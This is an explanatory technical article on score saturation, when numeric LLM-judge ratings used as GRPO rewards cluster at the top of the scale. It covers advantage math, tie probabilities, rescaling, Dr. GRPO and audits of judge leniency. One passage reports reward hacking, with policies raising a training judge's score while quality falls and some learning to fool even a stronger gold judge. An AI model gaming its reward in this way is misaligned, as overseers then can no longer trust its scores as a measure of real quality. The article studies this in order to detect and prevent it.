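# Score saturation when numeric LLM-judge ratings are used as rewards in reinforcement learning

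## How numeric judge ratings become a training signal

Score saturation is the clustering of ratings at or near the top of the scale when one language model grades another's answers. It matters because developers increasingly train language models on these ratings. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. A second model, the LLM judge, rates each answer with a whole number, say 7 out of 10, and the training algorithm then makes the highly rated answers more likely. As the policy improves, or learns what the judge tends to rate highly, more of its answers get a 9 or a 10. Many of these algorithms learn only from differences between the ratings of answers to the same prompt, so the ratings provide no training signal when all of those answers get a 10.

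### Why a language model does the grading

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer. In mathematics and programming, a short script can compare the final result with the known one, or run the code against tests, and return 1 or 0. Nobody can write such a script for a travel itinerary, a short story or a reply to a worried patient. Those answers have to be judged, and a language model does the judging because people are too slow. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models for up to 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024. A run of that length needs more than a million ratings of newly generated answers.

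The usual method is pointwise scoring, in which the judge reads the prompt and rates one answer without seeing any others. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well judges grade human mathematics, contrasts this with pairwise ranking, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Pointwise scoring needs only one call to the judge per answer, and it gives an absolute score that seems comparable across prompts.

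A judge's prompt typically defines each score. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses an additive five-point scale. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being direct, comprehensive and well organized, in the manner of an AI assistant, even if there is slight room for improvement. It earns the fifth for being "impeccably tailored" to the question, with expert knowledge and nothing superfluous. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with a score, which a script extracts.

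This leaves little room at the top of the scale, because a competent chatbot earns the first three or four points with ordinary answers. The last step has to cover everything that separates a decent answer from a superb one. In the same paper, the judge's average rating for answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even by the standards of 2024, was already about 4.1 out of 5.

Longer scales are common too. Liu and colleagues had their judges give a whole number from 0 to 9. One of the baselines in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) asks for a rating from 1 to 10, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and uses the result directly as the reward. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), the judge rates the answer from 0 to 10 on each of several criteria written for that question, and a weighted sum of the ratings becomes the reward. In every case, the training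 algorithm receives only one number per answer, without the judge's written reasons.

### One step of GRPO

Most of this literature uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. A raw reward means little by itself, since a 7 is poor on a prompt where the policy usually gets 9 but very good where it usually gets 4. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, therefore trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation.

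A step goes as follows. The policy samples a group of G answers (rollouts) to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Liu and colleagues used 8. The judge scores each answer, giving rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of those G rewards, and from them the advantage of each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Every token (word or piece of a word) in answer i then receives the advantage Aᵢ. The update raises the probability that the policy will produce those tokens in that context if the advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero, but a clipping rule limits how far one update can go. The updated policy then samples answers to the next batch of prompts.

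Suppose the judge gives four answers a 6, a 7, an 8 and a 9. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is the square root of 1.25, about 1.12.

| Judge's score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.5 | −1.34 |
| 7 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 8 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| 9 | +1.5 | +1.34 |

The update makes the answers with 8 and 9 more likely and the other two less likely, even though 7 out of 10 may be a good score. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have produced the same advantages. So would 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which is why converting ratings to the range from 0 to 1 makes no difference at this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the advantage in GRPO depends only on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

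Now suppose all four answers get a 10. The mean is 10, and both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard practice and sets the advantages to zero in this case. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the version of the formula that adds a tiny constant to σ, which makes the result exactly zero without a special rule. Either way, the four ratings don't move the policy, and the same would be true if they were all 2s.

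The judge's rating is sometimes only one part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a reward that combines a judge's rating of a piece of reasoning with a check on whether the reasoning led to a successful result. The paper proves that if the judge gives every answer in the group the same score, only the success check affects their ranking. Training continues and the advantages look normal, but the part of the reward meant to improve the reasoning no longer has any effect.

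### Two reasons for a row of 10s

When a judge gives similar high scores to a set of answers, the answers may be good and nearly equal in quality, or the judge may be lenient or fail to detect a real difference between them. The algorithm receives the same scores in either case.

*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on machine translation, gives examples close to each end of the range. In one, a Chinese headline reports a United Nations statement that Afghan democracy depends on women's political standing. Three English versions translate the last words as "political status", "political role" and "political clout". Gemini 2.5 Pro, rating each version alone, gave all three a 10. A strict editor would prefer "status", but a policy that never learned this preference would not be much worse.

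The other example is a restaurant notice. The Chinese phrase literally means a "seven-five discount", and by convention the customer pays 75% of the price. One translation correctly offers 25% off, and another incorrectly offers 75% off. DeepSeek-R1 gave both a 10. The wrong version is fluent and sounds plausible for a restaurant, and nothing in the input prompted the judge to check the arithmetic. The model can apparently interpret the idiom, since it gave the wrong version a 1 when it compared the two side by side.

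The tie matters little for the headline but a lot for the restaurant notice, because without the lost signal the reward does not discourage the policy from tripling the discount. A high average score in a training log doesn't show whether a tie is minor or hides an error like this one, so somebody has to look at the answers or have a better judge do it.

A fixed judge's ratings can also become less informative during training, because the policy changes while the judge does not. Any habit that earns a 10 from the judge becomes more common, whether or not it improves the answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy raises its score without raising the quality that the score should measure. To detect this, they use a training judge to supply the reward and a stronger model, the gold judge, to grade the answers without influencing the updates. Liu and colleagues used the open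 model gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its ratings. When those smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, the policy's reward kept rising while its scores from the gold judge began to fall, which is the standard sign of reward hacking. This check is only as good as the gold judge, though, and Liu and colleagues also found policies that learned to fool both judges.

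Saturation and reward hacking can occur separately. Scores can cluster at 10 because the policy has mastered the task, and a policy can raise its average score from 4 to 7 by exploiting the judge, while still scoring well below the maximum.

### The names in use

Researchers have approached score saturation in several ways and given it several names. Most of these names differ in whether the scores must be at the top of the scale and whether they must be exactly equal.

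Yang and colleagues use "score saturation" for a judge that keeps giving the maximum score to answers of clearly different quality. They measure it by the saturation rate, the share of answers that receive the highest allowed score. Their definition assumes that the judge is failing to tell answers apart. The term is more useful if it means only that many answers receive the maximum score, because the cause is usually what one is trying to find out.

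Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) coined the term "discriminative collapse" in *ArenaRL*, while training agents to plan trips and write research reports. As the policy improved, its answers grew more alike and their scores fell within a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. When the judge rated the same answers repeatedly, its scores for each one varied about as much as its scores for different answers. Discriminative collapse can therefore happen without scores tying or reaching the maximum, because noise obscures the remaining differences between answers.

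The remaining terms apply when all the answers in a group earn exactly the same reward, whether high or low. This is called "advantage collapse" by He and colleagues, while *EP-GRPO* (2026) uses "zero-variance collapse". In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) call the prompts that produce such groups "zero-variance prompts". Much of this work comes from mathematics, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so a group in which every answer is wrong counts the same as one in which every answer is right. Figures from those studies therefore measure how often groups tie because problems are too hard or too easy, not how often a judge's ratings reach the limit of its scale.

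Ties within a group can also be partial, and Zhang, Li and colleagues measure them in two ways. Their "reward tie rate" is the share of pairs within a group that have the same reward, and their "uniformity rate" is the share of groups in which all the rewards are the same. They give the example of eight answers, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Fifteen of the 28 possible pairs tie (53.6%), but the group is not uniform, so it still yields advantages. These train the model to avoid the two weak answers, but not to prefer any of the six at 0.8 over the others.

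### A precedent from 2024

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* built on earlier work on "self-rewarding" models, in which a single model writes answers, rates them and trains on the ratings. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers per prompt and rated each one eleven times on a five-point scale. The average of the eleven ratings became the answer's score. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer then formed a pair for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

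The paper's limitations section reports that the answers differed so little that the five-point scale often produced ties, which required averaging many judgments. As training went on, the answers approached the maximum score and further progress became hard to detect. In the same run, the judge had also drifted towards higher marks, which "accelerated score saturation".

One of the paper's experiments measured how much of the rise in scores came from the judge. The researchers had successive versions of the judge rate the same answers, written by the original Llama model before this training. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. Since the model writing the answers had not changed, the increase must have come from the judge. The cause was probably the way the judge was trained. A "meta-judge" compared pairs of judgments to decide which was more accurate, and by the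 second round it chose the judgment with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63% in the first. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers, and this restored some of the resolution it was losing.

Ties do more harm in GRPO than they did in the earlier DPO setup. A prompt whose answers all tie is useless to both methods, but DPO needs only one better answer and one worse one, so ties among the other five did no harm. Averaging helped too, because the average of eleven ratings from 1 to 5 can take 45 different values, while a single rating can take only five. GRPO uses every answer in the group and needs the scores during training, so repeated rating adds a lot of computation to each run. Liu and colleagues already gave their reasoning judges four nodes of eight GPUs each, as many as they used to train the policy. Rating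 every answer eleven times would multiply the compute the judges need. Rating each answer once, in whole numbers, brings the ties back, and the developer discovers a tie only after generating and scoring all the answers in the group.

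## What tied and nearly tied scores do to the gradient

GRPO updates the policy by adding up one push per answer. For each answer yᵢ there is a direction in which the policy's parameters can move to make that answer more likely, written ∇ log π(yᵢ). A group contributes

g = (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ)

to the update, at least for the first step after sampling, before clipping comes into play. Many implementations also penalize the policy for moving away from the model it started as. In a tied group, where every advantage is zero, only that penalty remains, so the group can do nothing except pull the policy slightly back towards its starting point.

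### How often groups tie

Suppose each answer to a prompt gets the top score with probability p. The policy samples its answers separately and a pointwise judge reads them separately, so the ratings for one prompt are independent, and all G of them reach the top with probability p^G. For groups of eight:

| Chance of the top score (p) | Groups tied at the top | Groups with exactly one lower score | Share of untied groups with exactly one lower score |
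|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 38% | 67% |
| 0.955 | 69% | 26% | 85% |

The last row is plausible, since researchers have recorded a saturation rate of 95.5% in practice. At that rate, the policy must generate and the judge must rate about 26 answers for each group that produces an update. Groups can also tie at a lower score, but this hardly matters when most answers get the top score. If p is 0.8 and every answer below the top score gets a 9, the chance that a group of eight ties at 9 is less than three in a million.

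These figures assume that every prompt has the same p. Real prompts differ, and the differences can only raise the average share of groups that tie at the top, because p^G rises more when p goes up than it falls when p goes down by the same amount. If half the prompts have p = 0.6 and the other half p = 1, the overall saturation rate is 80%, but 51% of groups tie at the top instead of 17%. Putting the overall saturation rate into the formula therefore gives a lower bound on the share of groups that tie at the top.

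The effect is large in real data. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) considers rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A group of G answers, each right with probability p, then ties when all are right or all are wrong, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. The paper applies this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. The formula predicts that 44% of groups of eight would tie, close to the 43% found by drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts. If the model had solved every problem exactly half the time, fewer than 1% of groups would have tied.

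Larger groups tie less often. At p = 0.955, a group of 64 ties at the top 5% of the time, but it requires eight times as many answers and ratings as a group of 8. Larger groups also don't help on prompts where the policy always gets the top score. On Big-Math, 17% of groups would still tie at G = 64. All 64 results were identical for 11% of the problems, which by these estimates would tie at any group size.

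Ties also become more common as training succeeds. *PAPO* (2026), a paper on combining correctness checks with graded reasoning, reports a run on Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards, in which the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while accuracy levelled off. The ties may have caused the plateau, but a policy that has learned what it can from its prompts would also produce more tied scores and improve less.

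### What rescaling can and cannot fix

A developer who sees the ratings bunch up between 9 and 10 may want to stretch that part of the scale. The simplest way is to replace each reward r with ar + b, where a is positive. The group's mean becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation becomes aσ, so the new advantage is

(arᵢ + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

which is the old one. This rules out a whole family of fixes, such as multiplying the scores by ten, subtracting the batch average from every score, or dividing by the spread of the whole batch before GRPO takes over. The constants a and b can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing anything. (The tiny constant that some implementations add to σ breaks the equality, but only noticeably when the rewards themselves are tiny.)

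Exact ties are harder to fix than near ties because any function of the score, whether multiplication, a logarithm, a power or a hand-made lookup table, gives equal scores the same new value. Telling two 10s apart requires information that the rating does not contain, such as a direct comparison of the two answers or the probabilities that the judge gave to the other possible ratings, which the expected score uses. Adding a random number to each score would also break the tie, but the policy would then learn from the random numbers.

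Applying a nonlinear function to the scores can still change the normalized advantages, but only if the group contains at least three distinct scores. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, points out that with only two values, the normalized advantages depend only on how many answers got each. So once a judge gives only 9s and 10s, no increasing function of the score changes the GRPO advantages.

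In a group with scores of 6, 9, 10 and 10, GRPO gives the 9 an advantage of +0.15, because the 6 pulls the mean below 9. If the developer first replaces each score s with 2 to the power of s, the gap between 9 and 10 becomes larger than the gap between 6 and 9, and the advantage of the 9 falls to −0.36. The two 10s remain tied. A steep function can therefore turn a mild reward for a 9 into a penalty, which helps if the judge has good reasons for withholding the tenth point but does harm if it withholds the point more or less at random.

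### One 9 among seven 10s

One might expect a gentle decline, in which the updates shrink as the scores draw together and reach zero when they meet. GRPO doesn't work like this. Consider a group with seven 10s and one 2. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is the square root of 7, about 2.65, so each 10 gets an advantage of +0.38 and the 2 gets −2.65. Now replace the 2 with a 9. The mean is 9.875, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65. The gap between the scores appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels. A gap of a thousandth of a point would give the same result. Only when the gap is exactly zero does the update disappear, and then it disappears all at once. (Here σ is the population standard deviation, which divides by G. Some implementations divide by G − 1, and the lone low score then gets −2.47.)

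*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), which studies how to allocate a limited number of strong checks on rewards, proves that no normalized advantage in a group of K answers can exceed (K − 1)/√K in size, which is 2.47 for eight answers. When all the scores but one are tied, the answer with the different score reaches that bound. A one-point difference on a whole-number scale can therefore produce the largest advantage the formula allows.

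A nearly tied group also produces a large overall update. Bay and Yearick proved that when k of a group's G answers get the higher of two rewards, the group's update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction of the higher-scoring answers and that of the lower-scoring ones. Their proof is for right-or-wrong rewards, but it also applies to 9s and 10s because the advantages are the same. In a group of eight, the factor is 0.50 for an even split and 0.33 when one answer's score differs from the rest. The nearly tied group therefore moves the policy about two-thirds as strongly as the evenly split one, if the directions differ by the same amount.

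This matters more as scores saturate. The share of untied groups with exactly one lower score rises from two in five at p = 0.8 to more than four in five at p = 0.955, so late in such a run the policy learns mostly from isolated 9s. GRPO pushes strongly against each of these, whatever the reason for the lower score. That is useful when a translation offers the wrong discount, but far out of proportion when a headline is only slightly less idiomatic.

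Finer scores have the same problem. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The quality gap is ten times as large in the first group, but the normalized advantages are the same. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a more extreme example from recommender systems, where the policy writes lists of items and the reward is the fraction of people who named an item. If one list in a group contains an item that only one of 40 people named, and the other lists contain nothing that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run with these fractional rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model diverged after about 850 steps. A run on another model, with a control on length, trained normally, so the paper treats the amplification as a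 worst case.

### Leaving out the division

The obvious response is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which leaves an advantage of rᵢ − μ. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, calling their variant Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They argued that the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, which they called a "question-level difficulty bias". They also stopped dividing by answer length, which had favoured long wrong answers.

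| Ratings in the group | GRPO: lower score / 10 | Dr. GRPO: lower score / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 10s, one 2 | −2.65 / +0.38 | −7 / +1 |
| Seven 10s, one 9 | −2.65 / +0.38 | −0.875 / +0.125 |
| Four 10s, four 9s | −1 / +1 | −0.5 / +0.5 |
| Eight 10s | 0 | 0 |

Under Dr. GRPO, a score of 2 among 10s counts eight times as much as a 9 among 10s. The update shrinks as the scores get closer and is still zero when they tie exactly. But the reward's scale now matters. Converting a ten-point scale to the range from 0 to 1 divides every advantage by about ten, much like cutting the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimizer, mostly cancels a factor that applies equally to every prompt, because it rescales the combined gradient of the batch. It doesn't restore the balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the developer has to choose the scale carefully.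 *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* multiplies its centred rewards by 6.

The original experiments don't establish whether leaving out the division helps with judge ratings. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1, and they removed both divisions together. Their main result, shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy, is probably due more to the change in how length counts.

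Experiments with graded rewards give better evidence. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as the answer's true value plus noise. If the noise is large compared with the true differences between answers, normalization scales it up to the size of a real signal. In the paper's experiments on open-ended tasks, with a reward model trained on human-style preferences, dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. Dropping it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* also compared the two settings, in a single diagnostic run, and the version without the division pulled ahead as training went on and reached a higher peak.

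The division also has benefits. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that it acts as an adaptive step size, and prove that under mild conditions GRPO converges faster than the same method without it. In their tests on two standard sets of mathematics problems, the different schemes gave statistically indistinguishable results with 7-billion-parameter models. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a one-parameter policy, for 150 steps. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. A rare success on a hard mathematics problem justifies a large update, because the checker is nearly always right about it.

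These results are compatible because the division amplifies whatever sets an unusual answer apart. This helps when the answer is a rare correct solution and hurts when the difference is noise in the grader's scores. A language model's choice between 9 and 10 seems closer to noise, though none of these experiments trained on whole-number ratings near the top of the scale.

### Two theorems about the spread of rewards

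Papers on low reward variance often cite two theorems showing that a small spread of rewards slows learning. Both theorems are correct, but they apply to GRPO less directly than they seem to.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any prompt x

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD(x)^(2/3)

V(x) is the expected reward on the prompt, and the left-hand side is the size of its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. STD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward over all the answers the policy might write, weighted by their probabilities. L is the output length, and γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the network's raw scores for the next token. The theorem assumes that the policy converts those scores to probabilities with softmax, as language models normally do, and that rewards stay within fixed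 limits, here −1 and 1. It applies to the exact expected gradient for one prompt, not to an estimate from a handful of samples.

If the gaps between rewards shrink to an eighth of their size, STD(x) does too, and the upper bound on the gradient falls to a quarter. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so a prompt has almost no gradient whether its likely answers all earn a 10 or all earn a 3.

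A similar bound holds for Proximal Policy Optimization at the start of each round of updates. Adam does not solve the problem for these prompts, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves each prompt's share as small as before. Of seven text-generation datasets tested with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base, three contained many prompts whose answers received low rewards with almost no spread. Reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to those prompts.

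A vanishing gradient at the start could in principle recover quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that it doesn't. They proved that the time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount is at least

C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is measured under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts, and C depends on the size of the desired gain, the length of the outputs, the network and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this minimum time ten times as long. The theorem again assumes a softmax policy and bounded rewards, and it also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The bound applies to gains in the true quality of the answers as well as in the training reward, so training can be very slow even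 when the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, if their scores are nearly equal.

In one experiment, researchers took the reward model that served as their ground truth and multiplied its rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking intact but removed nearly all the spread in scores on those prompts. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on the modified rewards improved much more slowly than policies trained on reward models that misjudged a third or more of the response pairs.

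However, they trained with RLOO, which, like Dr. GRPO, subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which cancels the effect of multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by 0.001. The same experiment with normalized advantages would have come out differently, perhaps with no slowdown.

The 2023 bound shows why. GRPO in effect divides each prompt's gradient by roughly STD(x), and dividing the right-hand side by STD(x) leaves 6 · L · γ · STD(x)^(−1/3). This limit grows as the spread shrinks, so it no longer forces the update towards zero, but the noise grows too. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training agents, proves that the error in the normalized gradient estimate has a floor that is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance, other things being equal. If the typical gap falls from eight points to one while the judge's noise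 stays the same, the variance falls 64-fold and the floor rises by the same factor. Low spread therefore slows learning under Dr. GRPO or RLOO, but makes it noisy under GRPO until the scores tie and learning stops.

Scaling up every reward by a constant doesn't solve the problem for methods without the division either. Razin, Wang and colleagues point out that it raises the variance but also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate. In their preliminary experiments, it did not change the pattern of results.

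Both theorems also describe the spread over all possible answers, not the spread within one sampled group. If 95.5% of a policy's answers to a prompt earn a 10 and the rest a 9, the standard deviation is about 0.2 points and the true gradient is not zero, but 69% of groups of eight tie. In the version without the division, these ties waste most of the answers the developer paid to generate and grade, but they introduce no bias. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) restates the standard result that the average update over many groups, including tied ones, is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient.

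### Groups that differ only because of grading errors

An untied group is no proof of a real difference in quality. Suppose all G answers to a prompt deserve the top score, but the judge marks each one down with probability q, independently of the others. The scores then differ with probability

1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G

where the subtracted terms are the chances that the judge marks down none of the answers or all of them. Sakib derived this for a checker that sometimes fails correct work. For groups of eight, the probability is 0.15 when q is 2%, 0.34 when q is 5%, and 0.57 when q is 10%. A judge that is right 19 times out of 20 thus creates a false contrast in a third of the groups that should have tied. Most of these have a single dissenter, so an answer as good as its neighbours gets the largest penalty GRPO can hand out.

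This is the tie formula again, with q in place of 1 − p. At a saturation rate of 95.5%, about 31% of groups remain untied, whether the other 4.5% of answers are worse or all the answers deserve a 10 and the judge mistakenly scores 4.5% of them lower. Rating the same answers again would help distinguish the two cases, because random errors would fall on different answers the second time.

If the slips are random, each of the eight answers is equally likely to be misgraded, so over many groups the errors make the gradient noisier without consistently changing its direction. Sakib tested this by training a 2-billion-parameter agent to use office software tools, with a checker that failed 10% of correct results. In one version the errors struck each answer separately. In the other they struck all the answers in a group or none, which makes false contrasts between correct answers impossible. The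 learning curves were almost identical, with a difference of 0.003 in the area under the curve and a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.033. Random errors at that rate did not visibly ruin the training, but three runs per version can't exclude a modest effect, and failing a whole group at once also removes any real contrast in it.

A language model's errors can also be systematic, though. If a judge tends to give a 9 instead of a 10 to short answers, or to answers that admit uncertainty, its errors don't cancel out. GRPO then pushes the policy away from that trait at nearly full strength in every group where the trait separates a 9 from the 10s, however small the judge's bias is.

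## How judges use their scales on fixed sets of answers

How often ratings tie depends on the judge's scoring tendencies as well as on the answers. Several researchers have studied those tendencies by giving judges a fixed set of answers and recording the scores. Because these audits don't train a policy to raise its scores, any crowding at the top comes from the judge and the chosen answers.

### Crowding at the top

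Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 score translations from seven test sets. In one condition, the judge rated each translation alone. In the other, it read all the translations of a sentence together (two to four), compared them in writing, ranked them and scored each one. The paper reports the saturation rate in both conditions, as well as ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs of translations that the judge's scores put in the same order as a reference based on human ratings or human translations. A tie counts as an error unless the reference also has a tie.

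| | Gemini, alone | Gemini, together | DeepSeek, alone | DeepSeek, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation rate, range over seven sets | 28–64% | 22–40% | 19–47% | 3–13% |
| Ranking accuracy, average of six sets | 56% | 70% | 52% | 68% |
| Ranking accuracy, set of idioms and slang | 51% | 89% | 47% | 82% |

Gemini's saturation rate improves far less than its accuracy in either row, partly because the saturation rate means something different when the judge sees the whole group. A high rate means ties when the judge rates each answer alone, but a judge that compares answers will often give a 10 to the one it rates highest. With the mix of group sizes that Yang and colleagues used, exactly one 10 per group produces a saturation rate of 29% without any ties.

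Even 64% is well below the level at which GRPO stops learning. If every prompt had the same chance of a top score, only 3% of groups of eight would tie at the top. Real groups would probably tie more often, because the test groups were unusually varied. Yang and colleagues noticed that human scores for randomly chosen translations also bunch near the ceiling, so they made sure each group in the human-rated sets included the best-rated and worst-rated translations of its sentence.

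*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found similar crowding in ratings of chat answers. Twelve open models each rated answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. Each prompt had one answer that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. Preferred answers often averaged above 8 out of 10, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically to judge, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

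The ratings were also inconsistent. Each judge rated each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's output partly random. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating for an answer 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40–50%. When good and bad answers differ by about a point on average, a random one-point error can hide or reverse the difference.

Some of this inconsistency comes from the temperature and would disappear at zero. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay grading, attributed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated ratings, depending on the judge, to the same temperature of 0.7. Lowering the temperature makes ratings more repeatable but doesn't spread them out.

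Whether scores crowd near the top of the scale can depend on the judge model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open models grade solutions to 70 research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each problem came with nine solutions written by language models, four right and five wrong, and one written by an expert. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B spread their scores over most of the scale, while two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, put most of theirs near 10. All four graded the same solutions under the same instructions, which reserved a 10 for a complete and rigorous solution. Because half the solutions were wrong, the Qwen3 judges' many high scores must have come from leniency.

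The Qwen judges ranked solutions almost as well as GPT-OSS-120B. A correct solution outscored a wrong one 71% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B and 69% with the larger Qwen judge, counting each tie as half a win. However, Son and colleagues averaged 64 ratings of every solution, which breaks many of the ties that would remain in a training run with one rating per answer.

Even with all those ratings, the Qwen judges' scores would make a poor reward. Each judge gave 53% of the wrong solutions a score above the average for the problem. GRPO rewards answers that score above their group's average, so if these solutions had formed a training group, it would have made more than half of the wrong ones more likely. This can happen when most scores are close to 10 and a few very low ones pull the mean below them.

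A judge can use the whole scale and still judge poorly. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of the problems, compared with 67% for the larger Qwen judge. Son and colleagues attribute this to the experts' terse style, since judges tend to prefer solutions that spell everything out in the usual format.

### Judges that are harsher than people

In essay grading, by contrast, language models usually give lower marks than humans do. Sunkavalli had twelve models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them gave lower marks on average than the human graders. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the humans, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. All twelve models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores,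 between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation would not learn where on the scale its ratings would fall.

On 1,400 English essays, all eleven judges tested were harsher than trained raters, by 12% to 31% of the scale on average. The two human raters differed by only about 1%. Llama 3.3 70B, the lenient judge in Portuguese, scored 19% of the scale below the human raters in English. Severity therefore depends on the task as well as the model. In English it also depends on how the instructions are worded, since the ranking of judges from lenient to harsh changed considerably when Sunkavalli paraphrased them.

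In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined how often judges use the top ratings. They tested fast, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, together with Jev, a classifier-like judge that returns a probability for each permitted rating and writes no text. On six of the seven sets of answers with graded ratings, all four judges gave lower ratings than people did on average. The gap was largest for essays by learners of English, rated from 1 to 5, where 36.3% of the human ratings were 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% of any judge's ratings.

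The labels overstate the gap somewhat, because Rao and Callison-Burch averaged two human ratings and rounded halves up. Individual raters gave a 4 or 5 in 25.4% of their ratings, still several times as often as any of these judges. The judges mostly ranked the essays sensibly but rated them too low. Adding one level to every rating raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's exact agreement with the labels from 30% to 60%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 14% to 47%. Two human raters agreed with each other 51% of the time.

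Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several explanations, including a reluctance to grant top levels and conventions that the human raters knew but the judges' instructions left out, but their data can't distinguish between them. Decider, a classifier-like judge from Perplexity, was an exception. It agreed with the human raters on the essays about as well as they agreed with each other, and whether it was harsh depended on how the half-way labels were rounded.

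These findings are compatible with the crowding that Girrbach and colleagues saw, because severity is measured against people's ratings and saturation against the top of the scale. A judge that averages 8 out of 10 is harsh if people average 9. The three language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested were harsher than people by between a quarter and half a level even on replies from AI assistants, the kind of text most chat training produces. The human translation scores that bunched near the top of the scale also show that a judge can match people closely and still produce many ties.

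Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so a judge's severity matters only because a policy takes longer to reach the top of a harsh judge's scale. Even that benefit is uncertain, because harsh judges can also produce ties by bunching their ratings lower on the scale. Jev's most common rating was 2, both for essays that people had rated 3 and for those they had rated 4 or 5.

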